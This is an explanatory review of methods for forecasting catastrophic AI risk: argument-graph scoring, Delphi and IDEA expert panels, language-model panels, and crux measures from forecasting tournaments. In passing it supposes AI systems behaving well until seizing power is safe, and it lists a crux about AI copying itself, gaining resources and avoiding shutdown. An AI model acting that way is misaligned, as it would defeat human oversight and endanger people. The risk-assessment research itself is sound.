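Suppose a claim has a base score of 0.5, two supporters with scores of 0.6 and 0.5, and one attacker with a score of 0.4. The supporters' combined score is 1 − (1 − 0.6) × (1 − 0.5) = 0.8. This exceeds the attacker's score by 0.4, so the claim's final score is 0.5 + (1 − 0.5) × 0.4 = 0.7.

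Counterarguments can also apply to other arguments. If someone answers the supporting argument that scored 0.6 with a rebuttal that scores 0.5, the supporting argument falls to 0.3, the combined support falls to 0.65, and the claim's final score is about 0.63. Readers can see how much the rebuttal changed the result.

The rule counts a repeated argument as a new one. If someone enters the 0.6 supporter again in different words, the combined support rises to 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.92 and the claim rises to 0.76. Double counting also affects likelihood ratios, but here its effect is limited. Combined support cannot exceed 1, so added copies can never raise this claim above 0.8.

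Other rules treat repetition differently. *Set Contribution Functions for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation and their Principles* (Naudot, Brännström and colleagues, 2026) lists several rules with their formulas. Applying four of them to the example gives the following results.

| Rule | Final score | Final score with the repeated supporter |
|---|---|---|
| DF-QuAD | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| Quadratic energy | 0.66 | 0.81 |
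| Euler-based | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| Euler-based, strongest argument only | 0.53 | 0.53 |

The last rule counts only the strongest argument on each side, so repetition doesn't affect it, but it also ignores the genuine second supporting argument. No formula can distinguish a new argument from a reworded one, so people still have to merge duplicates before calculating anything.

Naudot and colleagues also show that one argument's contribution can be hard to determine. In one of their graphs, which uses the quadratic energy rule, two arguments each lower the main claim's score when considered separately but raise it together. Researchers who removed arguments one at a time to find the important ones would misjudge this pair's combined effect.

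A more serious problem for catastrophic risks is that these scores are not probabilities. Suppose a forecaster thinks a catastrophe has a 2% chance and enters 0.02 as the base score, with the same supporters and attacker as before. DF-QuAD raises the claim to 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.4, or about 0.41. The same arguments now have a likelihood ratio of 34, compared with 2.3 when the base score was 0.5. A mildly favourable balance of arguments should not turn a 2% risk into a 41% risk, so it would be a mistake to use this rule to update small probabilities directly.

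### Where base scores come from

People have to supply the base scores, but Oren and Yun (2025), in *Eliciting Rational Initial Weights in Gradual Argumentation*, say that people struggle to give an exact number and often confuse an argument's base score with its strength after the other arguments have had their effect. This confusion leads to double discounting. In the earlier example of a 0.6 supporter with a 0.5 rebuttal, a reader who already has the rebuttal in mind may score the supporter at 0.3. DF-QuAD then applies the rebuttal again and reduces the supporter to 0.15.

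Oren and Yun's solution is to ask readers for a range for each argument's final score and work backwards to the base scores that could have produced it. They demonstrate it on graphs that contain only attacks. Under one of their rules, an argument's final score is its base score divided by 1 plus the total score of its attackers. If a reader puts an attacker between 0.8 and 1, the argument it attacks can score at most 1/1.8, or about 0.56. A reader who also puts that argument between 0.7 and 0.9 has contradicted themselves, and the software prompts them to revise their answers. This check detects contradictions, but a consistent set of answers can still be wrong.

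Researchers can also set some scores themselves. *Argumentation for Common Ground* (Cavatorta and Rago, 2026) uses graphs to look for peace agreements that both Israelis and Palestinians might accept, and gives every possible agreement a neutral base score of 0.5. In its illustration, an imaginary Israeli and an imaginary Palestinian disagree on two clauses, a freeze on settlement building and Palestinian recognition of Israel. Each likes one clause and rejects the other, but both rank an agreement with both clauses second among the four possible agreements. A neutral base score works there because only the ranking matters, but 0.5 would be an absurd starting point for estimating the probability of human extinction.

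A third source of base scores is voting. Each member of a group scores every argument between 0 and 1, and researchers can calculate a separate graph for each person. This seems the most promising way to compare experts, because it records who accepts which argument and does not require them to agree on scores first.

### Forecasting with argument graphs

Irwin and colleagues built a forecasting procedure in which people vote on arguments. A group starts from an agreed probability, and someone proposes a new one, with evidence if they have any. Members add arguments that the proposal is too low or too high, then reply with arguments for and against those arguments. Everyone votes on these replies and gives their own forecast.

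For each person, DF-QuAD turns the votes into a strength for every "too low" and "too high" argument, all of which start at 0.5. Subtracting the average strength of the "too high" arguments from that of the "too low" arguments gives a confidence score between −1 and 1. The procedure blocks any forecast that moves the proposal in the opposite direction from that score or changes it by a larger proportion than the score allows. In one example, the proposal is a 75% chance that the organisers will cancel or postpone the 2020 Tokyo Olympics, and a member called Alice has a confidence score of −0.5. She can lower the proposal by up to half, to 37.5%. To go lower, she has to change her votes or add an argument. Once every forecast passes, the procedure averages them, giving more weight to people whose past forecasts were more accurate.

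The blocking rule forces people to connect their numbers to their reasons, which few other methods do. But it would work badly for small probabilities. The limit is proportional to the proposed forecast, so even someone with a confidence score of 1 can at most double it in one round. A group that started at the superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction from AI would need three rounds of complete confidence to reach the experts' 3%, while going from 3% down to 0.38% would take one round and a score of about −0.87. A limit on the change in odds would treat increases and decreases equally. Weighting by past accuracy is also a problem, because extinction forecasts will never produce the outcomes needed to measure accuracy.

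Irwin and colleagues tested a prototype and concluded that the method could make forecasters more accurate. Cavatorta and Rago mention one other use of argument graphs in forecasting, from 2025, and call their own experiments on peace agreements preliminary. Nobody seems to have published a test of these graphs on a catastrophic risk.

As a sensible first test, researchers could graph the arguments about Carlsmith's disempowerment premise alone, where he and the superforecasters disagree most, without calculating a final score. One argument against the premise is that earlier failures would lead to recalls, laws and international agreements, much as nuclear accidents reduced the use of nuclear power. One in favour is that AI systems might behave well for years after deployment, until seizing power was no longer risky for them. Experts and superforecasters would vote on both arguments and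 any replies, and the researchers would look for the arguments on which the two groups' votes differed most.

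## Group procedures for reading, discussing and re-estimating

A list of arguments, or a graph with votes on it, affects forecasts only once people read it, discuss it and estimate again. If they do this in an ordinary meeting, the first number anyone mentions can become an anchor, junior people hesitate to contradict senior ones, and the most talkative person often wins the argument. Researchers have developed procedures that keep the exchange of reasons but weaken these other influences. Recent studies of AI risk have used two of them, the Delphi method and the IDEA protocol, and the organisers of the 2022 tournament designed their own.

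### The Delphi method

RAND, an American research institute, developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) describes the usual sequence of steps. The table lists each step with the problem it guards against.

| Step | What it guards against |
|---|---|
| Every expert gets the same briefing | Differences that arise because one person doesn't know a fact |
| Each expert answers alone and writes down reasons | Copying the first or most confident speaker |
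| A facilitator removes the names and summarises the answers and reasons | Deference to famous or senior people |
| The experts read the summary and answer again | Slips, misread questions and overlooked arguments |
| The group repeats the last two steps until the answers settle | Stopping while people are still learning from each other |

Panelists in a Delphi study exchange arguments only in writing, so the discussion depends on how much of their reasoning the facilitator's summary includes. A biologist on the panel can reply in the next round to the argument that one isolated tribe would be enough for humanity to survive, but would have little to reply to if the summary said only that "some experts doubted that AI could kill everyone". Even with a detailed summary, panelists can't ask whoever made an argument what they meant, and replies take weeks to arrive.

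The summary also contains the group's numbers, which can change people's estimates without any argument. Suppose an expert answers 20%, learns that the median is 2%, and lowers her estimate to 8%. She may have found the other experts' reasons convincing, or she may not have wanted to be the outlier. Researchers could separate these effects by showing the panel only the reasons, asking for a new estimate, and then showing the numbers and asking again.

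A three-round study typically takes three or four months. For a 1990 assessment of accident risks at five US nuclear power plants, several hundred experts estimated hundreds of quantities over several years.

### A Delphi study of 24 AI risks

The largest recent example on AI is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* by Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026). They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 of them (79%) completed all three rounds, held in September, October and November 2025.

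The experts rated only risks they said they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for AI systems whose decisions nobody can explain. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm it might cause over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once assuming the world carries on as usual and once assuming it makes pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a global collapse of democracy.

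Before the second and third rounds, the researchers sent out histograms of the answers, along with a summary of the experts' comments and the comments themselves, without names. In the summary on AI systems with their own goals, written by a language model, some experts expected sophisticated attacks on infrastructure by 2030, while others thought that AI has no real goals. Twelve original comments followed.

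The table shows the average probability of catastrophic harm for five of the risks.

| Risk | Business as usual | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18% | 11% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | about 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics (an AI "race") | 16.6% | 7% |

Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had an average of at least 10%. With mitigations, only five stayed above 10%, but all 24 remained at 5% or more.

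These figures are far higher than the tournament's, where the median probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 was 0.35% among AI experts and 0.01% among superforecasters in 2022. Much of the gap comes from the definition, because the tournament required the death of a tenth of humanity, about 800 million people, whereas a $100 billion loss could qualify here without any deaths. Some also comes from Saeri and colleagues reporting means, which a few very high answers can pull well above the median. They acknowledge that people who volunteer for such a survey may be unusually worried, and that experts may be most worried about their own specialities.

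Adding the risks up would also be a mistake. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% if the risks were independent, but only 10% if they all depended on the same underlying event. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for the joint probability, and they warn that the outcomes are probably correlated.

The experts also used five-point scales to rate how vulnerable different groups are to each risk and how responsible they are for dealing with it. They mostly judged AI users and the affected public to be the most vulnerable, and the developers of general-purpose AI and governments to be the most responsible. The study counted a rating as consensus if at least 90% of answers fell within one point of the median and a majority matched it exactly. The required majority is given as over 60% in the methods section but over 50% in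 the supplement.

By this rule, the panel reached consensus on 81% of the vulnerability ratings with a median of 5 ("extremely vulnerable"), but on only 14% of those with a median of 3. Saeri and colleagues infer that experts agree most about the extremes. But the rule exaggerates the contrast. On a five-point scale, a median of 5 means that at least half the panel answered 5, which nearly meets the requirement for a majority. A median of 3 is possible even if fewer than half answered 3.

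The study had no consensus rule for the probabilities, and experts disagreed sharply about how likely the worst outcomes were. The article doesn't report how far any answers moved between rounds, so it is hard to tell what two rounds of feedback achieved. The survey also filled in each expert's previous answers, which saved time but made leaving an answer unchanged the easiest option.

### The IDEA protocol

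IDEA stands for investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate. It is a modified Delphi method that adds a conversation. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, use it as follows:

1. Experts study the question and answer it alone, with reasons.
2. They meet to discuss the first answers.
3. Each expert answers again in private.
4. The researchers pool the second set of answers.

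The discussion lets experts question one another, which written summaries do not. Two experts can discover that one was thinking of an attack on a single company and the other of one on a whole industry. Experts first answer privately so that everyone has a position before the discussion starts. They also give their second answers privately, so nobody has to change their mind, or refuse to, in front of the group. They don't have to agree at the end.

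IDEA also changes how researchers ask for a number. Each estimate has four parts:

- the lowest plausible value
- the highest plausible value
- the best guess
- how confident the expert is that the truth lies between the lowest and highest values

Asking people for their lowest and highest estimates before their best guess is meant to reduce overconfidence. People who begin with a best guess tend to add a narrow margin on either side. Starting with the extremes makes them think first about how the answer could be very low or very high. They also choose their own confidence level, because most people find it hard to produce a range they are exactly 90% sure of.

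Those ranges are not comparable until someone puts them on the same footing. A common method is to stretch or shrink each side in proportion to the confidence:

new lower limit = best guess − (best guess − lowest) × (target confidence / stated confidence)

The upper limit works the same way. Suppose an expert gives a best guess of 10% and a range of 5% to 30%, and is 60% confident in the range. To get a 90% range, the researcher multiplies the distance from the best guess to each limit by 1.5, which gives 2.5% to 40%.

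The formula can give negative values for the small probabilities common in forecasts of catastrophe. If an expert gives a lowest value of 0.1%, a best guess of 1%, a highest value of 3% and a confidence of 50%, the lower limit of the 90% range is −0.6%. Stretching the ratios rather than the differences avoids this and gives a range of roughly 0.02% to 7%. Murray and colleagues instead fit each expert's answers to a probability curve limited to values between 0% and 100%.

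### Fifty estimates from each expert

The companion study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), applied IDEA to ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses. The harm it modelled is financial and far smaller than a global catastrophe, but the study shows how much work the protocol takes when an argument has many steps.

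Their model multiplies the number of attackers, the number of attacks each one attempts per year, the chance that an attack succeeds and the damage a successful attack does. The chance of success is the product of the chances of several steps, such as getting into the network and encrypting the files. Experts considered each quantity for AI systems at five levels of ability. A typical question was how likely a step would be to succeed if the attacker's AI could solve a given hacking task but nothing harder.

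In each round, each expert was asked for 50 estimates, covering ten quantities at five levels. Each estimate consisted of four numbers and a rationale, for a total of 200 numbers per round. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine accepted. Superforecasters led the discussion between the two rounds and probed the experts' reasons. The process takes weeks or months, and according to the methods paper, a single model requires up to a month of part-time work. Only this one of the project's nine models went to a human panel.

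The experts disagreed most about quantities with no upper limit, such as the number of attackers. These disagreements grow quickly when the model multiplies the quantities together. Suppose 100 groups each attempt 50 attacks a year, 2% succeed, and each success does $200,000 of damage. The total is $20 million. An expert who thinks AI will double all four quantities expects $320 million, 16 times as much, even though none of the four estimates is extreme.

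The researchers combined the panel's answers with a simulation that repeatedly picks one expert, draws a value for every quantity from that expert's ranges, and multiplies the values. The simulation never combines one expert's number of attackers with another's chance of success, so it avoids the error that comes from multiplying medians.

Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when they were far from the group's average, which would be sensible because disagreement from equally informed colleagues is a reason to be less sure. The correlation between distance from the average and width of range varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another, with a mean of 0.38. Some outliers were therefore appropriately cautious, while others were quite confident. There were also odd answers. One expert estimated that AI would reduce a quantity to a third of its level without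 AI, apparently having missed the baseline figure, and another gave the same answer for all five levels of ability.

Lorenz and Fritz later analysed this panel and found that a measure of the spread between experts fell by about a quarter after the discussion, from 0.73 to 0.55. The experts shifted towards the panel's average but seldom mentioned that average in their rationales. The shift could reflect learning or conformity, and it is not evidence of greater accuracy, because a group can just as easily converge on a wrong answer.

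An easy way to test whether experts are reading critically is to plant errors in what they read. In the methods paper, Murray and colleagues sent one reviewer twelve baseline probabilities with reasons, after falsifying three of the probabilities and the reasons for them. The reviewer objected to all three. They tested only one person, but a Delphi facilitator could similarly plant a bad argument in the briefing and count how many people notice, as long as everyone learns of the error before the final estimates.

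### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The 2022 tournament had fewer participants than the Delphi study of AI risks, but they could argue with one another directly, and many of their questions were much further from anything they could check. From June to October, 169 people took part, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. The experts worked on AI, nuclear war, biological risks, climate change or existential risk in general. The tournament had four stages:

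1. Participants forecast alone and wrote down their reasons.
2. They joined teams made up only of experts or only of superforecasters, discussed the questions and revised their forecasts.
3. The organisers merged these into mixed teams, which discussed the questions again.
4. Participants read the arguments of another team and made their final forecasts.

This order helps show when opinions change. If experts agree with one another after the second stage but do not move in the third, the obstacle is probably something that divides experts from superforecasters rather than a general unwillingness to update. The organisers offered prizes for persuasive rationales and rewarded people for predicting others' forecasts.

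The table gives the median probabilities of human extinction by 2100. For each specific risk, the experts are those who specialise in it.

| Cause | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Any cause | 6% | 1% |
| AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Engineered pathogens | 1% | 0.01% |
| Nuclear war | 0.5% | 0.07% |
| Causes outside human control | 0.004% | 0.004% |

The experts put the chance of a catastrophe, meaning a disaster from any cause that kills a tenth of humanity, at 20%, and the superforecasters put it at 9%. Both groups thought such a catastrophe was far more likely than extinction, and both ranked AI first among the causes of extinction.

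The discussion barely narrowed the gap. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues suspect that participants were looking to confirm what they already believed. As evidence, they report in their 2025 *International Journal of Forecasting* article that the participants most worried about AI gave particularly extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, when they might soon be proved wrong. These participants also overestimated how worried other people were.

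The pattern also fits other explanations. Someone who sincerely expects dangerous AI to arrive in the 2040s will also give high forecasts for 2100 and ordinary ones for 2024. Overestimating how many people share one's opinion is a common mistake, and sceptics can make it too. The design of the rewards may have mattered as much as the participants' psychology. Participants could win a prize for persuading others, and could do well at predicting the other side's forecasts while rejecting them all, but nobody earned anything for changing their mind when they should have.

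Participants had simpler explanations. One wrote that the discussion was spread too thinly over the tournament's 59 questions. He would have preferred to concentrate on a few points, such as when AI would become dangerous and how suddenly it would go from human to superhuman ability. He also thought the discussion produced most of its value within a couple of weeks, though it went on for nearly three months. A participant who spent 50 hours on the tournament would have had a little over three hours to read, forecast and argue about each of the 15 questions that the organisers suggested as a minimum, or 51 minutes for each of the full 59.

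Others complained about effort. In the group where only about a third of the members joined the discussion, most of them can hardly have tested their views against anyone else's, so a failure to converge there is weak evidence that the disagreement would persist after a serious attempt to resolve it.

The high dropout rate among experts can also move the median or hide a real change in opinion. Suppose five experts begin at 1%, 2%, 3%, 10% and 20%. If the first two leave, the median rises from 3% to 10% although nobody has changed their mind. Comparing only the people who answered at both the beginning and the end avoids this.

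Karger and colleagues accept that tournaments are of limited use in resolving disputes about transformative technologies. The Forecasting Research Institute's later project on AI risk addressed the main complaint by having a much smaller group focus on AI.

### Panels of language models

Researchers have begun to try language models as panellists because they cost very little and don't drop out or tire of answering. Lorenz and Fritz gave a model five roles, including a malware specialist and a threat analyst. Each "expert" received the evidence and produced an estimate with a rationale. Another instance of the model then summarised the answers without attributing them, and the experts revised their estimates.

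Lorenz and Fritz tested such panels on questions with known answers, because no one knows the true answers to the questions the panels are meant for. They took three sets of cybersecurity tasks on which other researchers had measured the success rates of AI agents. They hid one success rate at a time and asked the panel to estimate it from the others. Panels based on GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 were off by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average, and their estimates correlated with the true rates at 0.91 to 0.98. Guessing the average of the other agents' success rates gave errors of 12 to 20 points.

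The panels also responded to evidence. On two of the three sets, Cybench and CyberGym, the correlation was negative when the researchers withheld the names of the agents and the tasks, and rose above 0.9 when they supplied both. Nearly all of the improvement came from the agents' names. The models evidently had a good deal of information about which AI systems are better than others. That helped here, but it is little evidence of how well they would judge a kind of event that has never happened. The test also used only one round of answers, so it doesn't show that the Delphi part of the procedure helps. The panels were worse at judging their own uncertainty, and their ranges contained the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases.

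Lorenz and Fritz then repeated three studies that had used human experts.

| Human study | Where the models agreed | Where they did not |
|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted malware, two panels | GPT-5.1 was 5 points from one human panel on average | Opus 4.1 was 12.8 points from the same panel |
| Ransomware, nine experts | Probabilities | Number of attackers and attacks per attacker |
| Ice sheets and sea-level rise | Broad pattern of growing uncertainty | Amount of sea-level rise, especially in the distant future |

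In the malware study, the two human panels were 16.6 points apart. GPT-5.1 therefore agreed with one panel much more closely than the panels agreed with each other. This is impressive imitation, but it does not show which panel is closer to the truth.

The ransomware study produced a more useful result, because the model panels' rationales revealed an ambiguous question. Both panels gave surprisingly low figures for the size of a ransom. The briefing listed a 30% chance that a victim pays and an average payment of $550,000, and most of the panellists had multiplied the two to get $165,000, although the question was only about the payment. After Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, GPT-5.1 came within 6% of the human median. This agreement is less convincing than it would have been at the first attempt, because Lorenz and Fritz already knew which answers looked wrong. But a researcher could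 use model panels to find ambiguous questions with very little effort before asking nine busy people for 50 estimates each.

For sea-level rise, the human experts' median estimate of the ice sheets' contribution by 2050 under high warming was 120 mm, while both models' estimates were about 65 mm. For 2300, the two models' estimates differed by a factor of 2.6. Across the three studies, the models' estimates were close to those of human experts when the question was close to a known baseline and diverged when it required a long extrapolation, as forecasts of extinction by 2100 do.

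Murray and colleagues found something similar when they compared their nine ransomware experts with five roles played by Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's probability estimates were within 6% of the experts' on average, but its quantity estimates were up to 70% lower. In some cases, the experts' estimate of the increase in total risk was more than ten times the model's. A second round made little difference to the quality of the model's answers, so the researchers dropped it.

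One reason may be that a single model plays all five panellists. In the ransomware study, Lorenz and Fritz found that first-round answers differed by only 2.4 points when the same model played different roles, but by 4.8 points when different models played the same role. After the models received the summary, the gap between roles shrank to 0.5 points, but the gap between models was still 4.4. A narrow final spread in such a study therefore mostly shows that one model gives consistent answers. It would be better to build the panel from several models and measure uncertainty from their first-round answers, as Lorenz and Fritz recommend.

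Agreement with human experts can show that a model's answers fit the question and resemble those of informed people. That makes the model useful for testing a questionnaire or seeing how an estimate changes when new evidence arrives. When Lorenz and Fritz added ice-sheet observations that the original experts could not have seen, GPT-5.1's medians fell by 11% to 28%. But models are trained on what experts write, so they can repeat the experts' mistakes, and their agreement is not an independent check. This problem is worse for extinction from AI, because the tournament's 3% and 0.38% have been public since 2023, and a model that produced either number might be repeating it from its training data.

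## Finding the questions that divide the experts

When two groups still disagree about a risk after discussing it at length, researchers can look for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change the groups' forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute has looked for cruxes about AI risk in two studies and developed ways to score them.

### Two measures of a crux

To score a crux, a forecaster gives three probabilities: that the catastrophe will happen (p), that the answer to the crux will be yes (c), and that the catastrophe will happen if the answer is yes (p₁). The probability if the answer is no (p₀) follows from these:

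p₀ = (p − c × p₁) / (1 − c)

The institute's first measure is value of information, or VOI, which is how far the answer is expected to move one person's forecast. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, explain it mainly through examples. Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026), in *CruxBench*, a later paper with three authors from the institute, write it out as the expected fall in uncertainty:

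H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

VOI = H(p) − [c × H(p₁) + (1 − c) × H(p₀)]

H is zero when a forecaster is certain and highest when the forecast is 50%. The base of the logarithm only changes the units, and base 10 reproduces the institute's example.

Suppose A puts the risk of catastrophe at 1%, gives a crux a 10% chance, and would move to 6% if it happened. A would then have to move to about 0.44% if it didn't. B puts the risk at 20%, gives the crux a 40% chance, and would move to 26% if it happened and 16% if it didn't. The VOI is about the same for both, 0.0033 for A and 0.0032 for B. But A was already fairly sure there would be no catastrophe, so A had much less uncertainty to remove. The institute therefore also divides VOI by its maximum, H(p), which is the value of learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen. The crux is worth 13.7% of the maximum to A and 1.5%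 to B.

The second measure, value of discrimination or VOD, is how far the answer is expected to close the gap between two people. In percentage points, it is:

VOD = gap now − [c × gap if yes + (1 − c) × gap if no]

A and B are 19 points apart. They would be 20 points apart if the crux happened and about 15.6 if it didn't. If the crux has a 25% chance of happening, which is halfway between their own estimates, the expected gap is 0.25 × 20 + 0.75 × 15.6, or about 16.7 points. The crux is therefore expected to narrow the gap by 2.3 points, or 12%. The institute calls a crux convergent if it is expected to narrow the gap and divergent if it is expected to widen it.

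The expected gap narrows only because A and B disagree about how likely the crux is. If both gave it the same probability, each would expect their own forecast to stay the same on average, and the expected gap would still be 19 points (unless an answer could push A's forecast above B's). A good convergent crux therefore usually has to be something that one side expects and the other doesn't.

The institute's published VOD scores use a log scale instead of percentage points. They measure the gap between two people by how much each would gain in log score, a standard measure of forecasting accuracy, by adopting the other's probability if the other is right. If a and b are the two forecasts, A's gain is b log(b/a) + (1 − b) log((1 − b)/(1 − a)), and B's is the same with the letters swapped. If the crux happens, the gap between A and B grows by one percentage point, but the sum of their gains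 shrinks by 44%, because B's forecast goes from 20 times A's to only about four times A's.

### Conditional trees

To find questions worth scoring, the Forecasting Research Institute interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters for *Conditional Trees*, a study that ran from May 2022 to October 2023. Each gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then named events that would substantially change that estimate. Each event had to have at least a 10% chance, either outright or if an earlier event in the same tree had happened.

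The researchers turned these events into 75 questions with precise conditions. One was whether, by 2030, AI systems will do any of several things to a country's people, such as freezing the assets of at least 1% of them for more than a year or preventing at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election. Eight forecasters, seven of them official superforecasters, then gave probabilities for each question and for extinction given each possible answer.

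The researchers compared 13 of these questions with the ten AI questions that had attracted the most forecasters on two public platforms. Nine of the 13 had a higher VOI than any of the platform questions. Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were nine times as informative on average (p = .025). For 2050 to 2070, they were eleven times as informative, but the difference was not statistically significant. The best question from the interviews, on whether AI will cause large-scale deaths and the response will be ineffectual, scored 6.34% of the maximum VOI, compared with 0.28% for the best platform question, on whether researchers will succeed in aligning superhuman AI.

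But the platform questions are easy to beat, because people often choose a question because the event interests them, and the platforms were not trying to find questions that were informative about extinction. A harder test would compare the interview questions with ones that two or three well-read people wrote in an afternoon with the same aim. The result also rests on eight raters, so one person with large updates could raise a question's average substantially. The method took more than 20 interviews and a lot of question writing, and the institute recommends it only for important topics with ample research funding.

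The superforecasters preferred questions about concrete harm, while the experts preferred questions about advanced capabilities or whether AI had been successfully aligned. The institute is cautious about this difference because the samples were small, but it found a similar one in its second study.

### The adversarial collaboration of 2023

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to find or test the source of their disagreement. Karger and colleagues reported that neither side changed its views much in the 2022 tournament. Some readers blamed shallow discussion or a shortage of people who could argue the case for AI risk well. In April and May 2023, the institute tried again with 22 people, who spent eight weeks on a single topic.

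The organisers chose 11 sceptics (nine superforecasters and two domain experts) from the tournament. All had put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%, and they stood out for their rationales and for working well with others. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew a lot about AI. The organisers expected them to put the risk above 10%. The organisers began with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and then searched more widely.

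The organisers selected people for disagreeing, so the size of the gap is weak evidence of how much opinion differs in general. The sceptics may also have been unusually hard to persuade, since they had already spent months in the tournament and given low forecasts. But the organisers also picked people who argue well and listen to others, which should have made agreement more likely than in an ordinary sample.

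The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Only the sceptics had extra preparation. They read Holden Karnofsky's essays on why this could be the most important century in history, along with other texts on AI risk, and most attended three question sessions with AI risk experts. Every two weeks, each participant had a one-hour call with someone from the other group, in which they summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes. Staff moderated about 35 of these calls.

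Participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. The organisers turned 33 of them into questions to forecast in about ten minutes each, and developed the most promising into four questions to forecast in about an hour each. The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant extinction or a collapse in which the population stayed below a million, or world output below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

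| Group | Opening median | Closing median | Opening mean | Closing mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Sceptical | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |

Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised theirs. Three of the six said they did so because governments and the public were taking AI risk more seriously than they had expected. GPT-4 had just come out, and one participant went from 60% to 30% partly because of the reaction to the technology. The modest fall in the concerned group's median is therefore weak evidence that the sceptics persuaded anyone. A control group that simply forecast again after two months would have shown how much of the fall was due to the news. Among the sceptics, five raised their forecasts, four lowered theirs, and another corrected a typing error. Their median rose while their mean fell, so the group did not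 move clearly in either direction.

The argument about survivors in remote places explains only part of the gap. The organisers also asked how likely AI was to kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The median forecast was 32% in the concerned group and 1% among the sceptics, a factor of 32. For existential catastrophe, the groups' medians at the end of the project differed by a factor of more than 160.

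### The best cruxes

The table shows the median answers for some of the most informative questions, all of which resolve by 2030. "If yes" and "if no" are forecasts of existential catastrophe given that answer. Every figure is a separate median, so the figures in a row need not be consistent with each other.

| Question | Concerned: chance of yes | If yes | If no | Sceptics: chance of yes | If yes | If no |
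|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testers find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 25% | 22.8% | 1% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Respected alignment researchers change their minds | 20% | 6% | 32.4% | 3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Major powers go to war | 11.5% | 40% | 18.9% | 2% | 0.2% | 0.12% |
| Superforecasters change their minds | 30% | 28% | 16.7% | 5% | 1% | 0.02% |
| Technologies able to cause extinction are expected | 40% | 25% | 25% | 20% | 0.75% | 0.19% |

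The best convergent crux was the first question, whether METR, an organisation that tests AI for dangerous capabilities, or a similar group will find this set of abilities. Learning the answer was expected to narrow the gap for the median pair of opponents from 22.7 to 21.48 points, or by about 5%. The sceptics gave theoretical arguments little weight, but a demonstration would raise their median forecast tenfold. The concerned participants would worry less if AI improved for years without anyone finding such abilities. A convergent crux also needs one side to think the event more likely than the other side does, and the two groups put its probability at 25% and 1%.

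On most questions, an answer that mattered to one group hardly mattered to the other. For example, the concerned group's median forecast would fall to 6% if respected alignment researchers changed their minds, but the sceptics' would stay at 0.1%. Some popular topics were poor cruxes for both groups, including whether US growth would average more than 4% a year from 2023 to 2030, whether governments would require tests of AI models before release, and whether AI would write academic articles and popular apps on its own.

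Each group's best cruxes included whether its own peers would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is mostly because people trust their peers' reasoning, so they would take a change of mind as a sign of surprising new evidence. Deference could also explain the result. Either way, a crux about peers is not much help in planning research, because it doesn't specify what evidence would change the peers' minds.

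Each person's best crux was more valuable than these group medians suggest. Its median value was 5.3% of the maximum VOI in the concerned group and 9.5% in the sceptical group. The superforecasters question, one of the best for the sceptics, had a median of only 1.15% in their group. So members of the same group had different cruxes. Taking each person's highest score from 37 questions also picks up some noise, particularly because most of the forecasts took ten minutes.

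That noise could be large. One of the quick questions was about "escalating warning shots", two AI disasters of which the second kills more people. The concerned group's median forecast of existential catastrophe if this happened was 37%. The organisers later wrote a more rigorous version for longer forecasts, and the median fell to 17%. These participants gave 23% if it didn't happen, so the event now lowered their forecast instead of raising it. The new wording may have contributed, but the event could reasonably move a forecast in either direction. It would be evidence that AI is dangerous, and it could also frighten governments into acting, as a reader of *Conditional Trees* pointed out. Rosenberg and colleagues believe that most participants considered everything the event would tell them about the world, so their answers don't show whether they thought the event itself would raise or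 lower the risk.

### Understanding without agreement

The institute considered four explanations for the disagreement. One was that the two sides had not engaged with each other or did not understand each other's arguments. The hours they spent are evidence against this, as is a final survey in which each side listed the best arguments for both positions. The concerned participants' list of sceptical arguments closely matched the sceptics' list. Both groups mentioned how many things would have to go wrong, how hard it is to kill everyone, the lack of empirical evidence, and people's ability to control dangerous technologies.

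The sceptics' summary of the concerned group's case was a weaker match. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the concerned group's first argument, that survival requires many things to go right, was missing from the sceptics' version. Soares and Lifland made the same argument against Carlsmith's chain of premises. Three of the 11 concerned participants were dissatisfied with the sceptical group, while one sceptic was dissatisfied with the concerned group, and some people said that the other side had misunderstood them. A stricter test would mix each group's own arguments with the other group's summaries of them, and see whether readers from the first group could tell them apart.

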